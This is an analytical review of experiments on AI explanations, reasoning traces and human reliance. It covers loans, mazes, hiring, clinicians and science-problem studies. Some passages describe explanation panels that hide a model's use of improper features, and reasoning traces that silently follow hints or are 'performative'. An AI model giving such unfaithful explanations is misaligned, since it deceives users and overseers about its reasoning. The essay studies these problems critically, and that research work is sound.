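People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by verdicts given without an explanation, but the extra effect of adding an explanation did not detectably depend on their trust in AI. This fits the idea that people treated the explanation as a trustee, believing it on its own merits. The evidence is weak because the researchers measured trust only after the task and wrong explanations always accompanied wrong verdicts.

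For false headlines, people were less persuaded when the verdict did not follow from the explanation, even if the explanation was true. They were apparently checking the logic to some extent, but that would not protect them from an explanation that used a false but relevant "fact".

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. That comparison is less convincing, because people who already lean towards the truth have more room to move away from it than towards it. The paper also mislabels one of its trivia examples, treating the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange.

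Spillner and colleagues found with Eurovision songs that plausible explanations don't always persuade people. But few people can rely on memory to check a claim about an unfamiliar news story.

Explanations can also deceive users about the system's reasoning, not just about the facts. Lakkaraju and Bastani studied misleading explanations of a biased model in law and criminal justice. Spitzer and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such explanations can affect trust. In general, an explanation can mislead by leaving out a feature the model should not use and mentioning an acceptable feature that is correlated with it.

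For example, a diagnostic model might rely on patients' postcodes while its explanation panel shows missed appointments, which are more common in the same areas, as the reason. A simple model based on missed appointments could reproduce most of the diagnoses, so a fidelity test that only compared outputs would give the panel a high score. The clinician would see a respectable explanation and have no reason to suspect that the model relied on postcodes. This is the most harmful of the four combinations, because a mediator should reveal such a fault and the panel hides it.

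### Does distrust spread from one component to another?

Human-factors researchers study how people trust several automated aids used together, as in a cockpit. When one aid fails, people may lose trust in only that aid (component-specific trust) or in all of them (system-wide trust). An explanation panel and the model behind it are also two components that a user sees together.

Some of the results above look like system-wide trust. The middle tweet classifier was equally accurate with every kind of highlight, yet people reported less trust when the highlights were random. But Papenmeier and colleagues combined all their trust questions into one score, so we can't tell from their results whether people blamed the classifier, the highlights or both. Trust may also spread from an explanation to the system. *Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust* (Verhagen, Mehrotra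 and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by Dodge and colleagues that people who trust an explanation are more likely to trust the underlying system.

A panel and its model also differ from two instruments in a cockpit. A broken fuel gauge is no reason to doubt the altimeter, but an absurd explanation can be a good reason to doubt the model. Suppose a clinician thinks there is a 10% chance that the diagnostic model reasons badly and, independently, a 20% chance that the panel is unfaithful. Suppose also that either fault always produces an absurd bar chart, and that nothing else does. The chance of seeing one is then

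$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.28$$

If the clinician sees an absurd chart, the chance that the model reasons badly rises from 10% to 36% (0.10 / 0.28), and the chance that the panel is unfaithful rises from 20% to 71% (0.20 / 0.28). The clinician should lose trust in both, but more in the panel. If an engineer then proves that the panel is unfaithful, the absurd chart is no longer evidence against the model, and the chance that the model reasons badly returns to 10%.

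Researchers could test whether a loss of trust in the model is reasonable or has merely spread from the explanation panel. They could show people an absurd explanation, ask how much they trust the panel and the model separately, and then prove to half of them that the panel is broken. That half's trust in the model should recover, and if it stays low, they are blaming the model for the panel's fault.

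## Do explanations help people follow a system only when it is right?

If an explanation interface works as a mediator, people who use it to judge the underlying system should follow the system more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. An interface that people simply trust will tend to make them follow the system more often whether it is right or wrong.

### An experiment with loan applications

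The loan experiment by He and colleagues tested this directly. Its 306 participants each judged whether ten applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with a model's advice. The researchers chose cases so that the model was right about seven of the ten. In a pilot study, 20 people working alone got about 60% right, so the model was somewhat more accurate than they were.

One group saw the advice with no explanation, and another could explore it on a dashboard. Two groups chose questions by clicking buttons in a scripted chat. One version also steered them towards the three features they had named as most important. The last group could type anything to an agent running on GPT-4.

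In the table, RAIR is how often people switched to the model's right answer, and RSR is how often they kept their own right answer when the model was wrong.

| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Scripted chat with steering | GPT-4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the model | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
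| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Average time in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

All four interfaces significantly raised agreement with the model and lowered RSR. The evidence that they helped people accept correct advice is weaker. Only the plain scripted chat had a clearly higher RAIR than no explanation, and the overall test for RAIR (p = 0.026) missed the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers set to account for testing several hypotheses. Accuracy did not change significantly, and no group reached the 70% its members would have scored by always copying the model.

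These averages also reveal how often people followed right and wrong advice. Let *a* be the share of right advice that people ended up following and *b* the share of wrong advice. Because there were only two possible answers, anyone who rejected wrong advice was right, so

$$\text{agreement} = 0.7a + 0.3b \qquad \text{accuracy} = 0.7a + 0.3(1 - b)$$

Solving the two equations for each group gives the following rates, which rounding in the published figures could shift by a point or two.

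| Group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% | 1 point |
| Scripted chat | 90% | 87% | 3 points |
| Scripted chat with steering | 85% | 85% | 0 points |
| GPT-4 agent | 87% | 93% | −6 points |

People without explanations could barely tell right advice from wrong, and none of the interfaces improved on that. With the GPT-4 agent, people followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. These rates include cases where the person agreed with the model from the start, so some of the wrong answers were mistakes both made independently.

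The result for wrong advice depends on only three applicants, the same three for every participant, and the model was highly confident about two of them. Other applicants might have produced a different gap. The comparison between the agent group and the other groups is less secure because the researchers recruited the agent group separately, for a follow-up they had not preregistered.

The paper's tests don't support its abstract's claims that conversation can give people a better understanding of the AI and more trust in it than a dashboard does. Self-reported understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chats. Only one of three trust scales showed an effect, the one about whether the system is understandable and predictable. People with a dashboard or a scripted chat scored higher on it than people without explanations, but the chats did not score significantly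 higher than the dashboard.

He and colleagues suggest that the interfaces created an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something in more detail than they do. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure it. The chat records suggest another possibility. The 61 people with the GPT-4 agent sent it 1,946 messages, about 32 each, and some treated it as a second adviser, and therefore as a trustee, by asking for its own opinion on whether an applicant was creditworthy. If the second adviser draws only on the first one's reasoning, its agreement adds no new evidence, but a user might still count it as a second opinion.

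### When parts of a system agree with each other

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows how persuasive this kind of agreement can be. In its experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars in Germany were reasonable. The language model GPT-5.1 had separately assessed each car from its photographs, from its technical specifications, and from both together. All participants received the combined assessment as the AI's advice. Half also saw the two separate assessments, and half of each group saw written explanations.

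The advice was right for 75% of the cars whether or not the two separate assessments agreed, so people could not use that agreement to tell when the advice was right.

| What the researchers added | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Separate assessments, all cars | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |
| Separate assessments that agreed | 70.8% → 80.0% | 37.5% → 25.0% |
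| Separate assessments that disagreed | 68.8% → 69.4% | 46.2% → 46.7% |

Showing people the two assessments made them follow the AI more when the assessments agreed, including when the AI was wrong. It made almost no difference when the assessments disagreed. Both assessments came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested whether explanations increased agreement with the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong, and found no evidence that they did. Explanations made people significantly more likely to follow right advice, and the small fall in corrections of wrong advice could be due to chance, but these two results don't show that explanations had a selective effect. Right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so the study was better able to detect a change in how people responded to it.

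People's accuracy rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with both additions. Between those two groups, the share of right advice that people followed rose by 9.6 percentage points and the share of wrong advice that they corrected fell by 8.4 points. The effect on accuracy is

$$0.75 \times 9.6 - 0.25 \times 8.4 = 5.1 \text{ points}$$

People became more accurate by agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right. If the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have made them less accurate.

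### Pooled results

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have found similar results. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. Explainability therefore accounts for less than 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in the abstract, but it is weak on the paper's own scale.

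The results also varied so much between studies that, from the spread Atf and Lewis report, a new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from about zero to almost 0.4. They state that 30 of the studies measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews, and it is unclear how these would produce a correlation. Even a precise correlation would not show whether the systems deserved the extra trust.

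*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* summarises two other meta-analyses of performance. One covered 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The other found that AI advice improved people's performance, but that adding explanations did not improve it further. The loan and car experiments fit this pattern, since every group in both did worse than the AI.

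An average effect of zero could mean that explanations never matter, or that they help in some conditions and do harm in others. Several experiments have looked for conditions in which they help.

### When checking is easy

The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are the clearest case of explanations reducing over-reliance. Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. The explanation was a highlighted route to the suggested exit, and this route went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

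The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest maze, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, where it saved the most effort, but made no detectable difference in small and medium mazes. When the researchers replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong suggestions than with the line, and about as many as with no explanation.

The researchers then made the errors more obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. In another study, people over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

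Unlike most explanations, a highlighted route through a maze can prove that the AI's answer is right. If the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is correct, whether or not the route reflects how the AI found it. A bar chart explaining a loan decision doesn't allow this check, because the applicant may still default even if every bar is accurate. Medical explanations vary. A panel that points to a shadow on an X-ray lets the clinician look at the shadow, but one that gives "age" a weight of 0.2 leaves the clinician with nothing to examine.

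In the mazes, every wrong suggestion also came with a visible flaw, which real systems don't guarantee. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting the results by calling the AI's answers "suggestions" and, in the main part of each study, not telling people whether they had been right. Their results suggest that people can learn when to follow a system without first changing their opinion of it.

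### Making people think first

Designers can also interrupt quick decisions with "cognitive forcing", for example by making people give their own answer before they see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested several such features in 2021. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the features reduced over-reliance, but people also followed correct advice less often. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction might reject the most effective one.

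Answering first is not enough. Everyone in the loan experiment did so, but the explanation interfaces still made them give up more of their own correct answers.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) proposed intervening only when a person's trust is very low or very high. Each person in their experiments answered 30 questions. For each question, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms.

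The doctors' trust ratings were related to both kinds of error. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then showed some participants an explanation supporting the AI's answer whenever their trust was below 5. In these decisions, people rejected right advice less often, by 13% to 31% depending on the task, and their final answers were 10% to 19% more accurate than those of people who never saw explanations. Other participants saw reasons why the AI might be wrong whenever their trust was above 8. This reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Using both interventions worked better overall than either alone.

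Always showing supporting explanations was less effective and lowered the doctors' accuracy. This is a problem for the usual design, in which an explanation panel is always on the screen. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see explanations see many misleading ones and stop trusting them.

However, these explanations can't have taught anyone how the AI worked, because the AI in the main experiments was simulated. A program decided at random, with a set probability, whether each answer would be right, and the language model GPT-4o wrote the explanations separately. Any benefit came from the information they contained about the question, or from the extra thought they prompted.

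The delay may have contributed too, because people who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer. In another experiment, a 10-second pause with no explanation also reduced over-reliance among people with high trust. But delay probably doesn't account for the whole effect, because a 10-second "AI is thinking" message did not help people with low trust.

An explanation shown early in the session could also change how much people trusted the AI later. The low-trust decisions in one group may therefore come from a different mix of people than those in another, which weakens the comparisons at low and high trust. The method would also be hard to use in a hospital, because it requires an estimate of how much the clinician trusts the system. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour but could not do so accurately enough. Their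 participants also learned the correct answer every time, while a clinician may never find out whether a diagnosis was right.

### Conversations about explanations

Conversational explainers looked bad in the loan experiment, but conversation can help people understand an explanation they would otherwise misread. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people who were not AI experts. Participants had to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers, whose real accuracies were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%. They saw five images for which all three classifiers gave the same answer, so only the explanations differed.

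This comes close to a pure test of the mediator role, because participants could choose correctly only by using the explanations to judge the systems. After a first attempt, 20 people discussed an example explanation with a language model trained for the purpose, 20 discussed it with the original version of that model, and the other 20 read about it for 15 minutes. Everyone then tried again. Improvement differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.007), and those who had talked to the specially trained model did best.

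The researchers deliberately picked images for which the better classifiers had more sensible explanations. The experiment therefore shows that conversation can help people use an informative explanation, but not how often explanations are informative. Unlike in the loan experiment, participants had no advice to accept or reject. Zhang and colleagues asked about trust in the explanation methods, not in the classifiers.

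Evidence from clinicians is still limited. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) compared a conversational explainer with a dashboard for a model that predicts heart disease. They recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five because their questionnaires showed signs of AI-written answers or other misconduct. The remaining five included a radiotherapist, a medical student and public health students.

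Both interfaces used the same model and explanation methods. In the conversational version, a language model selected which method to run but did not receive the result, which the interface displayed through fixed templates. The language model therefore couldn't misreport the result. The GPT-4 agent in the loan experiment, by contrast, paraphrased the results.

When asked which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five people using the conversational version named the right one. All five dashboard users instead named the feature that mattered most across all patients, which the dashboard showed nearby. People rated the conversational version easier and clearer, typically by two points on a five-point scale, but the median trust rating was the same for both.

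One participant, asked to describe the predictive model, named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the conversation. Someone who thinks the two are the same can't use the explainer to judge the model behind it. Barbu and colleagues recommend separating them visibly on the screen. Their participants looked up information and did not diagnose anyone, so the study can't show whether either interface would help clinicians decide when to follow the model. Barbu and colleagues also describe a study by Samimi and colleagues in which 30 health professionals reported that conversation helped them understand a diabetes model's assessments, but that study had no dashboard for comparison.

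### Does trust explain the change in reliance?

Explanations may raise people's trust in a system, and that trust may then make them follow it. If so, trust would be a statistical mediator, meaning that part of the effect of explanations on reliance would occur through trust.

None of the experiments above reports a formal test of this for an explanation interface. He and colleagues come closest by publishing correlations between people's ratings and their behaviour. People who reported more general trust in the AI tended to have a lower RSR (correlation −0.20). Even if an interface raised trust by half a standard deviation, that correlation would imply that RSR fell by only 0.10 standard deviations. The dashboard lowered RSR by about 0.62 standard deviations, so trust would account for roughly a sixth of the effect. The real share is probably smaller, because general trust did not differ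 significantly between the groups.

The correlation may not reflect an effect of trust at all. People gave their ratings after making all ten decisions, so having followed the model may have led them to report trusting it. Some people are also more trusting of automation in general. This tendency had a correlation of 0.774 with trust in the AI and −0.186 with RSR. The correlation between trust and RSR among people who are equally trusting in general would be approximately

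$$\frac{-0.203 - (0.774)(-0.186)}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.774^2)(1 - 0.186^2)}} \approx -0.09$$

More than half of the original relationship therefore disappears once a general readiness to trust is taken into account.

Understanding does not explain the harm done by the GPT-4 agent any better. People whose choice of the three most important features was closer to the panel's SHAP ranking had a lower RSR (a correlation of −0.30), perhaps because people who adopt a model's reasons also adopt its answers. But agent users matched the ranking less well than dashboard users. If this kind of understanding explained the harm, agent users should have had a higher RSR than dashboard users, but theirs was much lower.

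Srinivasan and Thomason provide better evidence that trust affects reliance, because their participants rated their trust before each new decision. They grouped decisions by trust rating, calculated how often people switched to the AI's answer at each rating, and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between the ratings and these averages. Because these correlations are based on averages, they are not comparable with the figures from the loan experiment, which look far weaker.

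Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose the chance of switching rises steadily from 30% at a trust rating of 0 to 70% at a rating of 10, with equal numbers of decisions at each rating. The trust ratings then have a correlation of 1.0 with the average switching rate at each rating, but only about 0.25 with individual decisions. Barbu and colleagues cite a study of 223 dermatologists in which trust accounted for up to 24% of the variation in reliance, equivalent to a correlation of up to 0.49.

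If people rate their trust before they decide, the decision can't have shaped the rating, but something else could still affect both. The high ratings may come mostly from people who would follow any AI. Comparing each person's decisions at times of higher and lower trust would remove such lasting differences between people. Even then, a doctor who has just seen the AI get several diagnoses right has a good reason to follow it next time, and may rate their trust higher for the same reason.

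## How do people treat a language model's displayed reasoning?

Before they answer, many current language models generate a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, in which they restate the question, try approaches and check results. Unlike the panels discussed so far, the trace comes from the underlying system itself. Someone who reads the text on the screen may therefore feel that they are watching the model reach its answer, although that text is often not the trace.

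### What users see

A user may see the reasoning trace, a summary shown in its place, or a justification that a model wrote after the answer was decided. All three are fluent prose about the same problem, so they can be hard to tell apart.

The largest American laboratories withhold their models' raw reasoning traces. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, developers never receive the raw trace. A different model summarises it, and with current models such as Claude Fable 5.2, developers have to request the summary. OpenAI has a similar policy for GPT-6.2 Astra, which returns a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "thought summaries" as summarised versions of the model's raw thoughts.

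Other developers show more. The Chinese company DeepSeek's models return the trace itself in a separate field next to the answer (*Thinking Mode*). *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) lists Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as other models that return reasoning text. The policy can also differ within one company. OpenAI's hosted models don't offer the raw trace, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells anyone who hosts its freely downloadable gpt-oss models how to return it.

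All of these documents are for developers, who decide what to show their own users. A clinician using a diagnostic assistant built on one of these models might therefore see a trace, a summary or nothing.

In an example from OpenAI's documentation, the question is "What is the capital of France?" The reasoning summary, written in the first person, describes a wish to add a hint of the city's charm before settling on a direct answer. A reader can't tell whether that wish appeared in the trace or came from the summariser.

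### How faithful are traces and summaries?

A trace has a better claim to fidelity than a justification written afterwards, because the model generates its answer with the trace as part of its input. The trace can therefore help to cause the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes by which information can reach the answer:

- **Through the trace:** prompt → trace → answer.
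- **Around the trace:** prompt → answer.

If the information takes the second route, the trace can look sensible and agree with the answer without having contributed to it.

One common test of whether a reasoning trace is faithful is to put a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and see whether the trace mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which models frequently followed such hints without mentioning them. It also cites evidence that reasoning can be "performative", meaning that a model keeps generating it long after the answer is settled. But it notes that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to do the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) similarly describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

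Another test of a trace's fidelity is to count how many of its steps the answer depends on. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied this test to DeepSeek-V3.2 as the model classified 100 sentences as positive or negative. Only about 14% of the steps were necessary. When the researchers told the model to explain why each step was needed, the average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but the share of necessary steps barely changed, at 15.4%.

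A large model can probably rate a sentence without writing anything first, so low figures are unsurprising on this task. A step can also be unnecessary simply because another step repeats it. The result therefore doesn't show that a trace contributes nothing to the answer when the problem is hard.

A summary might misreport the trace it shortens, and even an accurate summary might describe a trace that had no influence on the answer. Anthropic states that summarisation preserves the key ideas, but gives no measurement to support this. The tests above examined reasoning that the models themselves wrote, and a user who has only a summary can't repeat them. *Lie to Me* also cites a study suggesting that internal traces may be more faithful than a model's visible output, which would mean that laboratories that withhold traces are withholding the better evidence.

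Conklin and North propose an interface in which users could remove a passage of reasoning and ask the model to continue without it. An unchanged answer would suggest that the passage hadn't mattered. They point out that a changed answer would be harder to interpret, because a model's output also varies between runs.

### Judging answers to hard science problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared all three kinds of text in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They took problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges and recruited high-school graduates, who knew some science but were unlikely to be able to solve them. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

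The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups of 25. The first group saw only the answer, the second also saw R1's full trace, and the third saw GPT-4o-mini's summary of the trace. The fourth saw a one-sided justification by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which the researchers gave the question and answer and told to explain why the answer was correct. The fifth saw V3's arguments for and against the answer.

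The study reports two figures from which we can work out how often people accepted wrong answers. Precision, *p*, is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, *r*, is the share of right answers that people accepted. Let *w* be the share of wrong answers that they accepted. Because there were equal numbers of right and wrong answers,

$$p = \frac{r}{r + w} \quad\text{and therefore}\quad w = \frac{r(1-p)}{p}$$

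With no explanation, *p* was 0.533 and *r* was 0.609, so *w* is 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533, or about 0.53. The same calculation for each group gives the fourth column below.

| What people saw with the answer | Precision | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| reasoning trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
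| reasoning summary | 55.4% | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| one-sided justification | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| arguments for and against | 59.1% | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

According to the abstract, traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept answers whether or not the answers are correct. The evidence that traces do this is much weaker than the abstract suggests. People who saw traces accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers, but only two points more of the wrong ones. In another table, which reports acceptance of wrong answers directly and has slightly different figures, the rate was marginally lower with traces (54.0%) than with no explanation (54.2%).

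Differences this small mean very little. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the standard error of each percentage is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or five points, and the standard error of a difference between two groups is about seven. The two-point rise with traces is well within that. So is the six-point fall with arguments for and against, which is the paper's main positive finding. Even the gap between one-sided and two-sided explanations, almost 12 points, falls short of the usual threshold of two standard errors. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because each person contributed four of the judgments. Only the increases in accepting right answers, with traces and with one-sided justifications, slightly exceed two standard errors.

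Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By this measure, false trust was highest with no explanation at all:

- no explanation: 47.3%
- one-sided justification: 43.9%
- reasoning summary: 43.6%
- reasoning trace: 41.9%
- arguments for and against: 40.9%

The paper attributes the high figure without explanations to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. That is reasonable, but people in the other groups had limited knowledge too, and the figures suggest that explanations helped them a little. The paper also states that only the two-sided explanations led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but its direct figures show that summaries did both too.

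### What two-sided arguments add

People shown traces accepted more right answers and more wrong answers than people shown two-sided arguments, but both groups had the same overall accuracy, 60.4%. Their accuracy was equal only because the AI was right exactly half the time. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the table, but the AI were right 90% of the time, people with traces would judge 73% of answers correctly, compared with 66% for people with two-sided arguments. If the AI were right 20% of the time, the figures would be 51% and 56%.

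Two-sided arguments therefore suit an unreliable system, or a setting such as a hospital where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. With a system that is right 90% of the time, people in either group would do better by accepting every answer.

The case against an answer may also be generic. In the paper's example, R1 solved a calculus problem correctly. V3 argued against the answer by listing mistakes that someone could make with such a problem, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but didn't identify any mistake in the solution. V3 had to produce objections to every answer, so people couldn't tell from the presence of objections whether an answer was correct.

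Two-sided arguments don't fit the mediator role well, because V3 wrote them without seeing how R1 had reached its answer. At best they inform the user about the answer, much as a second adviser would.

### Acting on a helpful trace

After each judgment, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided justifications, the highest rate for any type of text, and 56.5% of the traces, the lowest. Yet the traces were the only texts that R1 produced on the way to its answer, while a different model wrote the one-sided justifications afterwards.

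If a trace works as a mediator, answers should be right more often when people find the trace helpful. A rough calculation from the published figures gives 55% right answers when people found the trace helpful and 44% when they found it unhelpful. With helpful traces, people accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 43.9% of those were wrong. They therefore accepted a wrong answer in 38.1% of cases and a right one in 48.6%. Their judgments were correct in 55.8% of cases, so they rejected a wrong answer in 7.2% (55.8% − 48.6%). Wrong answers made up about 45% of cases (38.1% + 7.2%), which leaves 55% right.

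| How people rated the trace | Answers that were right (calculated) | Answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| helpful | 55% | 86.7% |
| not helpful | 44% | 35.6% |

A trace that people rated helpful raised the chance that the answer was right from 50% to about 55%, and with so few judgments even that increase could be luck. People's behaviour changed far more than this evidence justified, which suggests that they trusted the trace itself. However, they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

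The effect of a trace also seemed to depend on what people already knew. Among those who said they could not solve a problem, 46.7% of judgments were correct with no explanation and 58.9% with a trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, 80.0% were correct with no explanation and 63.6% with a trace. These subgroups are small, but the second comparison raises the possibility that displayed reasoning can lead people to set aside what they know.

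### When the user knows something the AI doesn't

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this possibility with 752 people acting as hiring managers. For each candidate, they decided whether the person would be hired, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again. They earned a small sum for each correct decision.

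A formula determined the right answer from ratings of education, experience and personality fit, with fit weighted most heavily. The AI never received the fit rating. Participants didn't see it for the first 20 candidates either, but they did for the next 20, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked it.

One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Another saw a brief account of its reasoning, and a third saw a longer account with three lines of reasoning that led to the same recommendation. The researchers condensed both accounts from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the accounts were closer to the summaries that commercial products show than to raw traces.

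| Measure | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, both lacking the fit rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, only the person having the fit rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from having the fit rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People used the extra information, since they agreed with the AI less and became more accurate once they had it. But agreement fell less among those who saw the AI's reasoning. The four-point difference in agreement is statistically clear but small in practice, at less than one extra agreement per 20 decisions.

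Chen and colleagues call agreement with the AI "trust", although it measures reliance. They conclude that displayed reasoning made people trust the AI too much and neglect what they knew. The accuracy figures fit this explanation, but they measure how much accuracy changed from the first half of the experiment to the second. The researchers report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when people and the AI had the same information. That improvement would shrink the gain between halves even if second-half decisions were just as good as without the reasoning.

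If the displayed reasoning had worked as a mediator, it would have helped people notice what the AI had left out. The reasoning covered only education and experience, so a reader who knew that a candidate's personality was a poor fit could see that the AI had not considered this. Yet displaying the reasoning increased agreement by at least four points in the second half, compared with one or two in the first, although agreement was already near 90% in the first half and had less room to rise. Three lines of reasoning had about the same effect as one. People seem to have responded more to the presence of reasoning than to its content, so the reasoning looks like a trustee, or like the empty explanations in the meal-planning app.

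The task was artificial, and the participants were not professional recruiters. A clinician who has examined the patient may hold on to that knowledge more firmly than someone who has just read a rating on a screen. Chen and colleagues suggest that experts could instead be more easily swayed if the reasoning uses the authoritative language of their field.

### Flawed reasoning and a confident tone

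Displayed reasoning can expose a bad system only if people notice when the reasoning is bad. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how often they do. Each of 800 people saw one picture and a description of a social situation, along with an AI's step-by-step reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

The researchers started with reasoning they had checked for errors. In some cases, they removed an important step, inserted a contradiction, or added an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

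| Reasoning shown | Said it contained an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

According to the abstract, people often equate trust with agreement "regardless of flaws in the model's reasoning". The results in the table are more encouraging. Contradictions and invented details lowered trust by about a point, so the reasoning did mediate trust here, with people judging the system by what they had read.

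Flawed reasoning lowered trust mainly when people noticed the flaw. Among those shown flawed reasoning, people who reported an error gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who reported none gave it 3.12, close to the rating for sound reasoning. Some of this difference may have arisen because people who disliked the verdict were readier to find fault with the reasoning. The question about errors also prompted everyone to look for them, which an ordinary product doesn't do.

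Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice, and they were also the most common in practice. Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six models that handle both images and text, and found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of cases. This is especially concerning for reasoning summaries, which leave things out by design. If a summariser drops the weakest step of a trace, it creates the kind of flaw that people are worst at spotting. A second model could check for gaps. When the researchers told a model to look specifically for missing steps, it caught 90% of them but also wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning.

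The researchers also varied the tone, using words such as "perhaps" for a hedged version and "definitely" for a confident one. The share of people who reported an error was 50.4% with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Average trust hardly changed, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70.

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people scrutinize reasoning less. Fewer people reported an error when the wording was confident, and the effect is statistically significant. But the percentages for each tone appear to include people who saw sound reasoning, since all of them are lower than the average of about 58% who reported an error across the three flawed versions. Some of the drop with confident wording could therefore be a drop in false alarms. Park and colleagues do report that the effect was largest for missing steps, where people had the fewest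 other cues.

A confident tone makes displayed reasoning a weaker mediator of trust, because people become less likely to report a problem even though the reasoning is no better. When the reasoning is summarised, the tone also comes partly from the summariser. If "possibly dengue" in the trace becomes "dengue" in the summary, the clinician loses a useful warning.

### Displayed reasoning in real conversations

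People in experiments have to judge an answer, but in ordinary use they can carry on without doing so. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations, using a language model to label each user's next message. In about 71% of the cases where the chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation, the user went on without visibly questioning it.

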